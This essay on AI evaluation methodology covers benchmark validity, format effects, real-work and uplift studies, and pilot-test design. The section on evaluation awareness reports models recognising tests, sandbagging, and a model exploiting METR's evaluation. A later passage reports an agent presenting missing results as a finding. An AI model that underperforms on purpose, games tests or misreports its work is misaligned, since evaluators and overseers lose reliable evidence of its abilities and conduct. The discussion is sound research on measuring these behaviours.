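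ImageNet also shows that rankings can carry over to new data even when scores don't. In 2019, researchers built a new version by following the original procedure for collecting pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Later studies with other image collections also found large drops and stable rankings. If bookkeeping tests behave similarly, "system A is better than system B" is a much safer claim than "system A gets 90% of entries right". But the shop's owner needs the second kind of claim, because the better of two systems may still be too unreliable to use.

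Deciding whether to use the AI requires evidence that the test doesn't supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka, adapting three conditions from Kane, say the rule for acting on a score should reflect the costs and benefits, be fair to different groups, and not cause harmful side effects. A rule such as "use any AI that scores above 85%" fails the first condition if it treats an understated tax bill as no worse than a misfiled receipt. It might fail the third if, after two years, nobody at the shop could spot a wrong balance sheet. An owner can reject the AI for these reasons and still accept that the 90% accurately measured its bookkeeping knowledge.

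Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, which is useless if even one span fails. An evaluator who already has 1,000 good keyed questions would therefore gain little from writing another 1,000, and would support the owner's claim better by checking how the AI handles 20 real month-ends.

### Two good studies can make a bad argument

The evidence for different steps often comes from different people, and together it may not support the conclusion. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates this with legal research. Suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it gets the relevant documents, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both studies are correct, but they don't show that the reviewed memos are sound, because neither measured how often the tool misses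 relevant cases. If it overlooks a decisive court case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't look for missing cases, a fifth of the memos are still defective.

Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later test by Magesh and colleagues (2025) that found two of these tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

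The argument can fail even when the studies cover the same systems and the same work. Suppose two AIs each prepare 100 sets of accounts, which the owner then reviews:

| | Faulty accounts | Faults the owner catches | Faulty accounts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI, mostly obvious errors | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Stronger AI, mostly missing entries | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Overall, the owner catches 32 of 40 faulty sets of accounts, or 80%. Based on that average, we would expect two of the stronger AI's faulty sets to get through, but five do. The stronger AI scores better on any test of its own work, yet the shop ends up with more faulty accounts by using it. To discover this, an evaluator has to record what kinds of errors each system makes as well as how many.

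Reynolds recommends writing down five things about each study before combining it with others: the system evaluated, the cases, the conditions, the outcome, and the time period. If two studies differ on any of these, the argument needs extra evidence to connect them.

Sometimes it is easier to skip the chain and give the AI last year's records, then compare its accounts with the bookkeeper's, month by month. This would provide little evidence about bookkeeping ability in general, but it would test the AI directly on this shop's work. With only 12 months to compare, the AI could get every month right and still have a true failure rate as high as 22% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, if the months are independent).

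### How much evidence benchmarks provide

Bean and colleagues looked for validity evidence in published benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that clearly didn't qualify, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each.

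| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A contested definition of the ability, among papers that gave a definition | 47.8% |
| Items chosen only because they were readily available | 12.3% |
| Some items chosen for that reason, alongside other methods | 27.0% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to | 53.4% |

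An argument that the tasks resemble real ones was enough to meet the bar for the last row. In the reviewers' detailed counts, only 23 papers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, though the reviewers considered another 119 benchmarks realistic already. Evidence for extrapolation, the step that most users of a benchmark care about, was therefore rare.

The papers rarely claimed more than their own definitions allowed. The reviewers found the claims consistent with the definition in 435 of 453 answers. But this consistency is a weak safeguard if the definition is disputed, because a paper can define "reasoning" narrowly and readers can take the word in its ordinary sense.

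The percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. Two reviewers coded each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a version of kappa that assumes chance picks every answer equally often. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Agreement was probably better on some questions than others, since it is easier to see whether a paper reports a confidence interval than to decide whether a definition is contested. The detailed counts list 225 contested definitions and 203 widely accepted ones, which would make the contested share about 53% instead of 47.8%, so the evidence only supports saying that about half are contested.

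A carefully written test can still mislead, as one of the review's examples shows. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong school students that many evaluators have used to test AI. Students can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. Bean and colleagues point out that results on these problems wouldn't predict performance on problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

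This is a hard case because nothing is wrong with the exam. The answers are correct, and a model that scores well may well do so again on next year's AIME. The restriction on the numbers is harmless for students, who can use a calculator afterwards. It matters for a claim about what a model can work out unaided, but much less for a claim about an agent that can run a program to do the arithmetic. A bookkeeping exam has the same weakness if every invoice is for a round number of pounds.

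### Tests designed for people

A more basic objection is that a machine may not have a stable ability for a test to measure. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that psychological and educational tests are calibrated for a specific human population, and that interpreting an AI's results as human-like traits is an "ontological error".

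An accounting exam can be short because abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who can explain how to treat a customer's deposit can almost certainly add up a column of figures, so the examiner doesn't have to check. An AI might explain deposits perfectly and still add up the column wrong. A pass would then be weaker evidence of accounting ability for the AI than for a person, even if their answers were identical.

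One response is to check whether there is anything stable enough to make predictions from. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did this with 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand an item can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of applied sciences, and working out what other people think. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top level of 5 or more. GPT-4o rated every item, and its ratings of a sample correlated on average at 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

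They then ran 15 language models on the items. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new item's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. A single average score couldn't predict or explain this failure. The ability estimates don't depend on how other models or people performed.

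Zhou and colleagues tested how well demands predict success by training a simple statistical model for each language model, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the item is to guess. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen item the language model got right has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen item it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

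| Items to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Items from tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 |
| Items from whole benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 |

A benchmark average would score 0.5 here, because it gives every item the same chance of success. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. These two models solved about 70% of the items, so always predicting success would have been right only about 70% of the time.

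Ratings of an item's demands predicted success on benchmarks the predictor wasn't trained on. This answers part of the objection, because it wouldn't happen if AI performance had no stable pattern. But it doesn't show that models have 18 separate human-like abilities. Some of the predictive power comes from features such as how long or unusual an item is. The predictions were also less accurate on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models, which lead today. The models date from early 2025 or before and the items were text questions, so the method is much less tested on tasks like a month-end close.

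The same ratings also reveal flaws in existing tests. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also requires considerable use of several other abilities, which weakens its discriminant validity. Some tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the tests' demands differ so much.

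A second reply avoids the question of whether abilities exist inside a model. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes defining an ability by its place in a network of predicted relationships. A model with more "bookkeeping ability", for instance, should make fewer errors at month-end, and the ability should be distinct from writing fluently about accounting. The term is useful if the predictions hold, whatever is going on inside the model, and the evaluator should stop using it if they fail. This requires more of evaluators than predicting success on individual items, but it gives more meaning to the words they use to describe the results.

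Both replies accept much of the objection. A human exam can be a useful source of questions for an AI, but evaluators can't assume that the evidence that it works for people also applies to an AI.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify 746 records of conversations and agent sessions as tests or real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

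The models answered direct questions about whether a record came from a test, so the results show what they can recognise when asked, not how often they think about it while working. The scores also depend on which models' sessions are used for comparison. All the models tended to classify sessions by Claude models as real use, so a different selection could change the ranking. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this.

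Some models that seem to know when they are being tested are only recognizing the format of the questions. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 smaller open models, of which 24 could tell tests from real use better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714. They then used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had seemed aware dropped to about chance, because they had been treating anything that looked like a benchmark question as a test.

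It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests under the original wording and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. But telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance further, to 12.2%, so they may have become more cautious for reasons other than recognising a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

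Most of this evidence concerns how models tend to behave, which changes more easily under observation than what they are able to do. Knowing that it is being tested doesn't enable a model to produce a correct set of accounts. But the model can do worse on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or exploit the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. Awareness is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that a model can't do something than for the claim that it can, provided the evaluator has ruled out cheating. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is the reassuring result.

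The risk probably differs between formats:

- Keyed questions are easy to recognise, and a deliberately wrong letter looks just like ignorance. A high score is still hard to fake without the answers.
- In written answers and expert-judged work, a model could hold back or write to please the grader. Requests that closely resemble ordinary work should give less away.
- Agent tasks may be the most exposed. In a 2025 study that Li and colleagues cite, the best AUROC was 0.95 for agent sessions and 0.83 overall. An agent that recognises a simulated shop may also take shortcuts that it wouldn't take with real money.
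- Uplift studies should be the least exposed, because real people talk to the model in their own words. Even so, many participants bringing the same unusual task could look suspicious.

Rewording a test is an unreliable way to disguise it. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight, even neutral paraphrases made 13 of 36 models significantly worse at answering, while other models improved. A better check for the bicycle shop would be to mix a few test months, built from realistic records, into the AI's ordinary work and compare the results with its scores on the official test. If the AI does much worse on the mixed-in months, the official score overstates what the owner can expect, whether or not awareness of being tested is the cause.

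## When formats disagree about the same ability

Comparing a bookkeeping test with real months of work is one example of measuring the same ability in two formats to see whether the scores agree. The scores often disagree. An AI might pick the right account for 90% of the bicycle shop's invoices when it sees a list of accounts, but for only 65% when it has to name the account without a list.

To find out how much the format matters, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same. The same models should answer the same questions, with the same tools and number of attempts, and the scoring should be equally accurate in both formats. Rewritten exam questions can come close to meeting these conditions, but comparisons with real work usually can't, because the content changes along with the format. It also helps to compare results item by item, because a model can score 60% in both formats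 by solving different questions in each.

### One question in four forms

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide the closest match in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They started with multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, and kept those that at least three of four language models judged suitable for rewriting. The models then rewrote each question as a true/false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. This produced 11,842 questions in four formats, with three wordings of each. A tested model counts as solving a question in a format if it gets at least two of the three wordings right.

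The table shows the results for GLM4-9B, a small open model. Liu and colleagues don't correct for guessing, so the last two columns are rough estimates.

| Format | Score | Expected from guessing | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 62.6% | 50% | 25% |
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 3% to 25% | 30% to 46% |
| Fill in the blank | 24.8% | about 0% | 25% |
| Open question | 26.6% | about 0% | 27% |

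The ranges for multiple choice are wide because some questions have four options and others about ten, and because a model may guess the same way on all three wordings or differently each time. Even so, the correction removes the whole advantage of true/false questions over open ones, while multiple choice keeps an advantage of between 4 and 20 points.

The item-by-item results reveal more than the averages. GLM4-9B solved 12.1% of the questions in all four formats. That figure would be about 2% if success in one format were unrelated to success in another, and 24.8% if the model could solve every question it got right as a fill-in in the other formats too. The actual figure is near the middle, so the formats have a lot in common, but the model failed about half of the questions it could answer by filling in the blank when they appeared in at least one other format.

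Some of that inconsistency comes from the rewriting. If a rewrite changes the answer to a question, a consistent model will look inconsistent, and human annotators who checked a sample scored the rewrites 91.7% for preserving the original answer. Grading may also contribute, because a panel of three models scored the blanks and open answers, although the panel agreed with people 95% of the time on a sample of 200 responses.

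Which model looks better can depend on how an evaluator combines formats. GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of questions in at least one format, ahead of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at 74.0%. But Llama solved 15.3% in all four formats, compared with 12.1% for GLM4-9B. Counting questions solved in at least one format gives more credit for lucky guesses, since a model that knows nothing would still get half of the true/false items right.

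Liu and colleagues also trained GLM4-9B further. Extra training on multiple choice alone raised its multiple-choice score from 47.7% to 53.2%, but its open score stayed at 26.6% and its fill-in score fell by 2 points. The same amount of training spread over all four formats raised the open score to about 31%. Training heavily on multiple-choice questions can therefore raise a model's score on them without making it better at answering the same kind of question in its own words.

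All of these models are small or old by current standards. Consistency improved with size (GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats), so the gap may be much smaller for today's leading models.

### Looser matches

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) tested stronger models on questions about running an electricity system. Experts in 35 areas wrote and reviewed the questions. The models answered them as multiple choice, first from memory and then with web search, and finally answered a reworded subset as open questions.

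EPRI reports that leading models scored about 83% to 86% on multiple-choice questions, and that accuracy fell by about 27 points on open-ended questions. Web search added only 2 to 4 points. The 27-point drop was measured on models from 2025 (GPT-5 and Grok 4 led the multiple-choice results) and may not hold for later ones.

The two scores may not cover the same questions. The American Public Power Association describes the comparison as the same questions asked in two forms, but EPRI reworded only some of them. If the multiple-choice average covers the whole set, part of the drop could come from which questions EPRI chose to reword. Guessing also accounts for some of the drop. With four options per question, the usual correction for guessing lowers the multiple-choice score from 85% to 80%, which is still 22 points above the 58% for the reworded questions. Guessing alone can't easily explain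 a gap of that size, but the model may also have ruled out wrong options or used other clues in the options.

The top models in EPRI's tests scored between 46% and 71% on expert-level open questions. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 83% to 86% on multiple choice, because they cover only the hardest material. But their wider spread suggests that open questions separated the models much better than multiple choice did.

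The gaps are much larger in *EduArt*, an art history benchmark by Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026). Twelve models answered 871 questions in seven formats, drawn from Italian school exercises and American high-school exams. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on ordinary multiple choice and 23.9% on filling in blanks without a word list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice and 6.2% on finding the wrong words in a passage.

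Spinaci and colleagues conclude that knowing art history and being able to use that knowledge are distinct capabilities. That may be true, but their design can't show it, because each format has its own questions and the fill-in-the-blank questions may test harder facts. The scores are also hard to compare because ordinary multiple choice is all or nothing, while most of the other formats give partial credit. Their statistical model adjusted for language, images and which AI was answering, but it couldn't adjust for how obscure each fact was.

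Two of their results suggest that something besides knowledge was involved. After the adjustment, models did worse on blanks with a word list than on blanks without one. A list should make the task easier, so the questions or the scoring probably differed. It is also odd that Opus 4.6, one of the best models on multiple choice, got only 23.9% when 57% of the models solved a typical open blank. It may have misunderstood the exercise or returned its answers in a format that the scoring program didn't recognize.

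The researchers also ran every question a second time, asking for a justification of two to four sentences. On fill-in-the-blank questions with a word list, this changed individual models' scores by between −35 and +41 points. The same models answered both times, so changes this large don't reflect differences in their knowledge of art history. An evaluator who sees a gap of 70 points between formats should read a few dozen of the failed answers before drawing conclusions about ability.

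### A benchmark index and a week at the office

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. Hong (2026) explains in the article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch also gave these two and four other models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

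Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in an earlier round of the test. The tasks included graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about as much background as a new employee would, and got one attempt per task without help. The score was the share of rubric items the work met.

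*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% in that October round. Their index scores were 166 and 169, so the two measures agreed fairly well in October but not in November. The Claude model's index score did rise, to 174 for Fable 5.2 according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), but the index did not reflect Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra at Epoch's work.

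The size of that lead is uncertain. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, a test with 11 tasks and one attempt at each has a margin of error of about ±17 points on the average difference. A 17-point gap could then be a large real difference or a modest one enlarged by chance.

This comparison is also far from the ideal design. The models are the same, but the content, task length, tools and scoring all differ, so we can't tell which difference caused the gap. The models' mistakes offer a partial clue. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Few benchmark questions allow this mistake, because the evaluator has already designed the experiment.

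Benchmarks of paid work have a similar limit. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed GDPval and two other benchmarks and found their tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do a whole job.

A real-work test can also err in the other direction, by understating what AI can do. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. Removing solved tasks makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but it lowers the average score and makes AI look further from doing Epoch's work than it is.

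### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers want

A cleaner comparison keeps the work fixed and changes only how it is judged. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) does this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, had attempted bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. METR asked four active maintainers of the projects whether they would accept the repairs that passed the automatic tests.

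The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 bugs, without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs. The projects had accepted all 47 at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose repairs were accepted for 34% of bugs gets an adjusted score of 50%.

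After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points lower than the test scores, compared with 35 points lower without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of all the bugs, and that maintainers would have accepted its repairs for about 23% of all the bugs, or 33% after the adjustment.

METR reports a standard error of 2.7 points for the 24-point gap, but that calculation treats the 68% acceptance rate for human repairs as exact. Because that rate is based on only 47 repairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap is real, but it is measured less precisely than the standard error implies. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly over time, but regards this as only weak evidence because the result disappears when the analysis includes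 only the models that led the field at release.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests had passed incorrect work. They rejected others that worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to detect.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise after getting comments. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made them more likely to accept the AI's code. The models are now more than a year old, so the study is better evidence about how tests and maintainers differ than about what current agents can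 do.

### What happens when people use the AI

Even when a maintainer judges the result, the AI did the work alone. An uplift study instead measures how much access to an AI changes what people achieve.

The evaluator has to assign access to the AI at random. Otherwise, people might save it for easy tasks, or the keenest users might already be faster workers. The two-group design that Pencharz and colleagues describe also adjusts for differences in people's ability and expertise. When each task is short enough, an evaluator can randomise the tasks instead, so that everyone does some with AI and some without. Differences in skill between people then matter much less, and the evaluator needs fewer participants.

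In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%.

Anyone forecasting from benchmark scores would have predicted a useful time saving. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own. METR's *Research Update* (2025) adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour, and the trial included many tasks that take people an hour. METR says the slowdown surprised its own researchers and other experts.

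The difference between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer can explain part of this disagreement. In GDPval's time formula, a person redoes any work that isn't good enough. If instructing the AI and checking its work takes a quarter of a task's normal time, and the AI succeeds 46% of the time, the expected time is 0.25 + 0.54, or 79% of normal. If only half of those successes are good enough to keep, it is 0.25 + 0.77, or 102%. The AI's benchmark score is the same in both cases, but in the second it no longer saves time.

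This is only an illustration, and METR says more cautiously that the gap makes the slowdown "slightly less surprising". The developers also had far more knowledge of their projects than the AI had. A benchmark score doesn't measure how fast the person would have been without help, so the score alone couldn't have predicted the result.

The trial's result soon became dated. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because as AI became more useful, more developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

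Evaluators can't tell from one trial whether a cheap format predicts uplift in general. They would need scores on that format and uplift results for several models on similar work, to see whether the models with higher scores also help people more. AISI hoped its long-form tasks would closely track the results of a range of uplift studies. By the time evaluators had enough uplift results to check this, the models would probably be out of date.

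### Is the cheap test wrong, or is it measuring something else?

When two formats disagree, the one that is easier to run may be wrong, in which case the evaluator should repair or drop it. But both scores may be right and describe different abilities. The evaluator should then report both and say which one matters for the decision.

Correcting known errors is a good way to start separating the two. In the study by Liu and colleagues, true/false scores looked much better than open scores until the correction for guessing removed the difference, so that gap was almost entirely measurement error. Reading the failures also helps. A repair that passes the tests without fixing the bug exposes a fault in the tests, but a working repair that a maintainer rejects for its style does not, because the tests measure whether the code works, not its style.

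Choosing an answer and producing one seem to draw on the same knowledge but also on some separate skills. The best evidence for separate skills comes from changing one score without the other. Extra multiple-choice training raised GLM4-9B's multiple-choice score by more than 5 points while its open score stayed the same, which would be hard to explain if both formats measured only what the model knew. But the overlap between formats was also far greater than chance, which suggests that they measure much of the same ability. The separate skills seem to matter more for some models than for others.

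Some gaps fit neither reading. The lowest EduArt scores may come from a model misunderstanding the instructions, and part of the 17 points in Epoch's test may be chance. Rerunning EduArt with clearer instructions and Epoch's test with more tasks would be an easier way to find out than developing a theory about what each format measures.

In general, the second reading explains more of the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and the first explains more of the gaps between short-answer formats. But both readings can lead to the same decision. A multiple-choice score may accurately measure how well an AI assigns invoices to accounts on the bicycle shop's list, and still be a bad reason to let it write to the tax office.

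There is no standard adjustment for converting a score in one format into a score in another. EPRI's 27-point gap is an average over particular models and questions, and extra training on multiple choice alone would widen it. An evaluator who has a model's multiple-choice score and wants to know how well it answers open questions has to test it on some.

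## What a pilot test is designed to learn

Suppose the evaluator plans to write several hundred open questions about the bicycle shop's accounts and pay accountants to grade the answers. If the wording confuses people, or the accountants can't agree on grades, much of the money will be wasted. In a pilot test, the evaluator runs a small part of the evaluation first, to find such faults while they are still cheap to fix.

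Most guidance on designing pilots comes from medicine, where full trials are slow and expensive. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016), a set of reporting guidelines, defines a pilot trial as one that carries out a planned trial, or part of it, on a smaller scale. Researchers use the pilot to learn whether the full trial can and should be done and, if so, how. They then run the full trial to learn whether the treatment works. Similarly, AI evaluators use a pilot to check that the test works before using the full run to measure what the model can do.

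### Dry runs, baselines and small evaluations

A *software dry run* checks that files load, replies arrive and the program saves the scores. It is worth doing before a pilot, but it doesn't check the questions themselves, so it won't reveal, for example, that a question has two right answers.

A pilot needs only a few people to find out whether the task is possible and where people get stuck, while a *human baseline study* needs enough people for a precise score. If three out of three bookkeepers finish a task in a pilot, the evaluator knows it can be done, but the completion rate among all such bookkeepers could still be as low as 37% (the lower limit at 95% confidence).

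A small full evaluation measures the AI with fewer items. Medical researchers often confuse the equivalent in their field, a small trial, with a pilot. *A website for pilot and feasibility studies* reports that many of them use pilots to test whether a treatment works, though the pilots are too small to tell, and that some call a small, underpowered trial a "pilot". *How to avoid describing your radiological research study incorrectly* points out that if a feasibility study were large enough to answer the main question, nobody would need the larger study.

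Evaluators shouldn't report pilot scores as capability results. A model that gets 14 of 20 pilot questions right scores 70%, with a margin of error of about ±20 points. The evaluator may also rewrite six of those questions after the pilot, and the 70% would not apply to the revised test. In that case, the evaluator should report that six of the 20 questions needed rewriting, and why.

A pilot can still suggest what to study next. *A tutorial on pilot studies* quotes one dictionary definition that includes searching for possible effects worth following up. If a model does surprisingly badly on the pilot's three tax questions, the evaluator could put more tax questions in the full run, but three questions are too few to support a claim about how well the model handles tax.

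### Eight questions for a pilot

| Question | Data to collect | Change if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Do people and models understand the instructions? | Testers' descriptions of the task in their own words; answers that miss the point or come in the wrong form | Reword the question and state the form of answer required |
| Can a competent person finish, and how long does it take? | Completion, working time, and where each person got stuck | Supply missing material, cut the task down or allow more time |
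| Do graders agree? | Two independent grades for each answer, with reasons, criterion by criterion | Rewrite the criterion, add an example or replace a grader |
| Are items too easy or too hard? | The share of systems that get each item right | Swap some items for harder or easier ones |
| Do items separate stronger from weaker systems? | Each system's result on each item | Check the key and the wording, then repair or drop the item |
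| Can a system pass by a shortcut? | Scores with the question or files hidden; records of successful runs | Remove the clue or improve the checker |
| Is the environment safe to run? | Deliberate attempts to reach outside systems; records of what agents did | Cut the connection or the permission before any further run |
| What will the full run cost? | Model fees and human minutes per attempt, including failed attempts | Use fewer items or attempts, or cheaper grading |

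### Testers and graders

The person who writes a question can easily miss that it is unclear. A tester who sees only the question can reveal where it doesn't match the grading guidance, such as when the guidance requires something the question doesn't mention. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also often see questions become "exam-like" when they should resemble a real user's request, so the bicycle shop's owner would be a useful tester alongside an accountant.

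How the evaluator pays testers can distort the findings. When AISI paid people a base rate per answer plus a bonus for each correct one, some typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on. In a pilot, this could make a good question look impossible. For large experiments, AISI now asks colleagues how they would collect the money without doing the work. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, though it may encourage people to work slowly, which would make tasks seem to take longer than they do.

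Language models are a cheap substitute for human testers, and AISI tries out its questions on both. But *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) cites studies in which simulated students' errors didn't match those of real students. A model may notice an ambiguous question, but the evaluator needs human testers to find out where people get stuck.

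*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) offers a good design for pilot tests of grading. The researchers took a checklist for appraising published studies, applied it to studies of post-traumatic stress disorder, and compared human and model answers to each question. They then revised the checklist and measured agreement again, including in other subject areas. Measuring agreement on each question shows which questions need revision, and testing the revised checklist on new material shows whether the changes help beyond the cases that prompted them.

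Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note that disagreement between graders can come from poor guidance or from a poor grader. The evaluator needs the graders' reasons to tell which. If two accountants interpret the same criterion differently, the evaluator should rewrite it, but if one of them overlooked a sentence in the answer, the criterion may be fine.

The evaluator also has to decide how many answers to grade twice. The margin of error for an agreement rate uses the same formula as for a test score. With 50 answers and 80% agreement, it is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about ±11 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Fifty answers are therefore enough to detect a very unreliable rubric but not to tell a mediocre one from a good one. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers, or 200.

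In *BLUEX v2*, two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 paired judgements. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about ±3 points. But they came from only 55 answers, each judged on several criteria. If the reviewers either agreed on every criterion for an answer or disagreed on every one, the margin would be about ±6 points. Counting answers is therefore safer than counting criteria when planning a pilot.

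### Item difficulty and discrimination

*Item analysis* uses the results on each question to find questions that add little or may be faulty. A question's *difficulty* is the share of test takers who get it right, so a high number means an easy question. Its *discrimination* is how much better strong test takers do on it than weak ones.

Suppose six AI systems, A to F, take a pilot test of 40 bookkeeping questions, scored against an answer key. A, B and C have the three highest total scores. The table shows six of the questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Discrimination here is the share of A, B and C that got the question right minus the share of D, E and F that did.

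| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up three receipts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Spread an insurance premium over a year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | +0.67 |
| Correct a refund recorded twice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | +0.67 |
| Give the duty on an unusual import | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| Decide whether to pay a second, identical invoice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 33% | −0.67 |
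| Restate last year's accounts after a stock error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The first and last questions can't separate these six systems. A few like them may still be worth keeping, because an easy question shows whether a system can follow the instructions, and a very hard one leaves room for future models to improve. But a question that no system answers correctly might be broken, so a person should solve it first. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of finding bugs in open-source software, every model failed the same 13 of the 77 challenges, but each of those 13 had a confirmed vulnerability to find.

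The insurance question separates the stronger systems from the weaker ones, because all three stronger systems got it right and only one of the weaker ones did. The other three questions are equally difficult, with 33% of systems answering each correctly, but the stronger systems did better only on the refund question. The import question may depend on an obscure fact that A and E happened to know. On the invoice question, the weaker systems did better. If the key says not to pay because the invoice is a duplicate, but A, B and C all said the owner should check whether the shop had ordered twice, their answer is better than the key's. The evaluator should then add the order records to the question or change the key.

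With so few systems, these numbers are very noisy. If two of six systems get a question right for reasons unrelated to ability, there is a one-in-five chance that both are in the weaker half. Among 40 questions, a few good ones could easily look bad. Negative discrimination is therefore a reason to reread a question, but not enough to justify deleting it.

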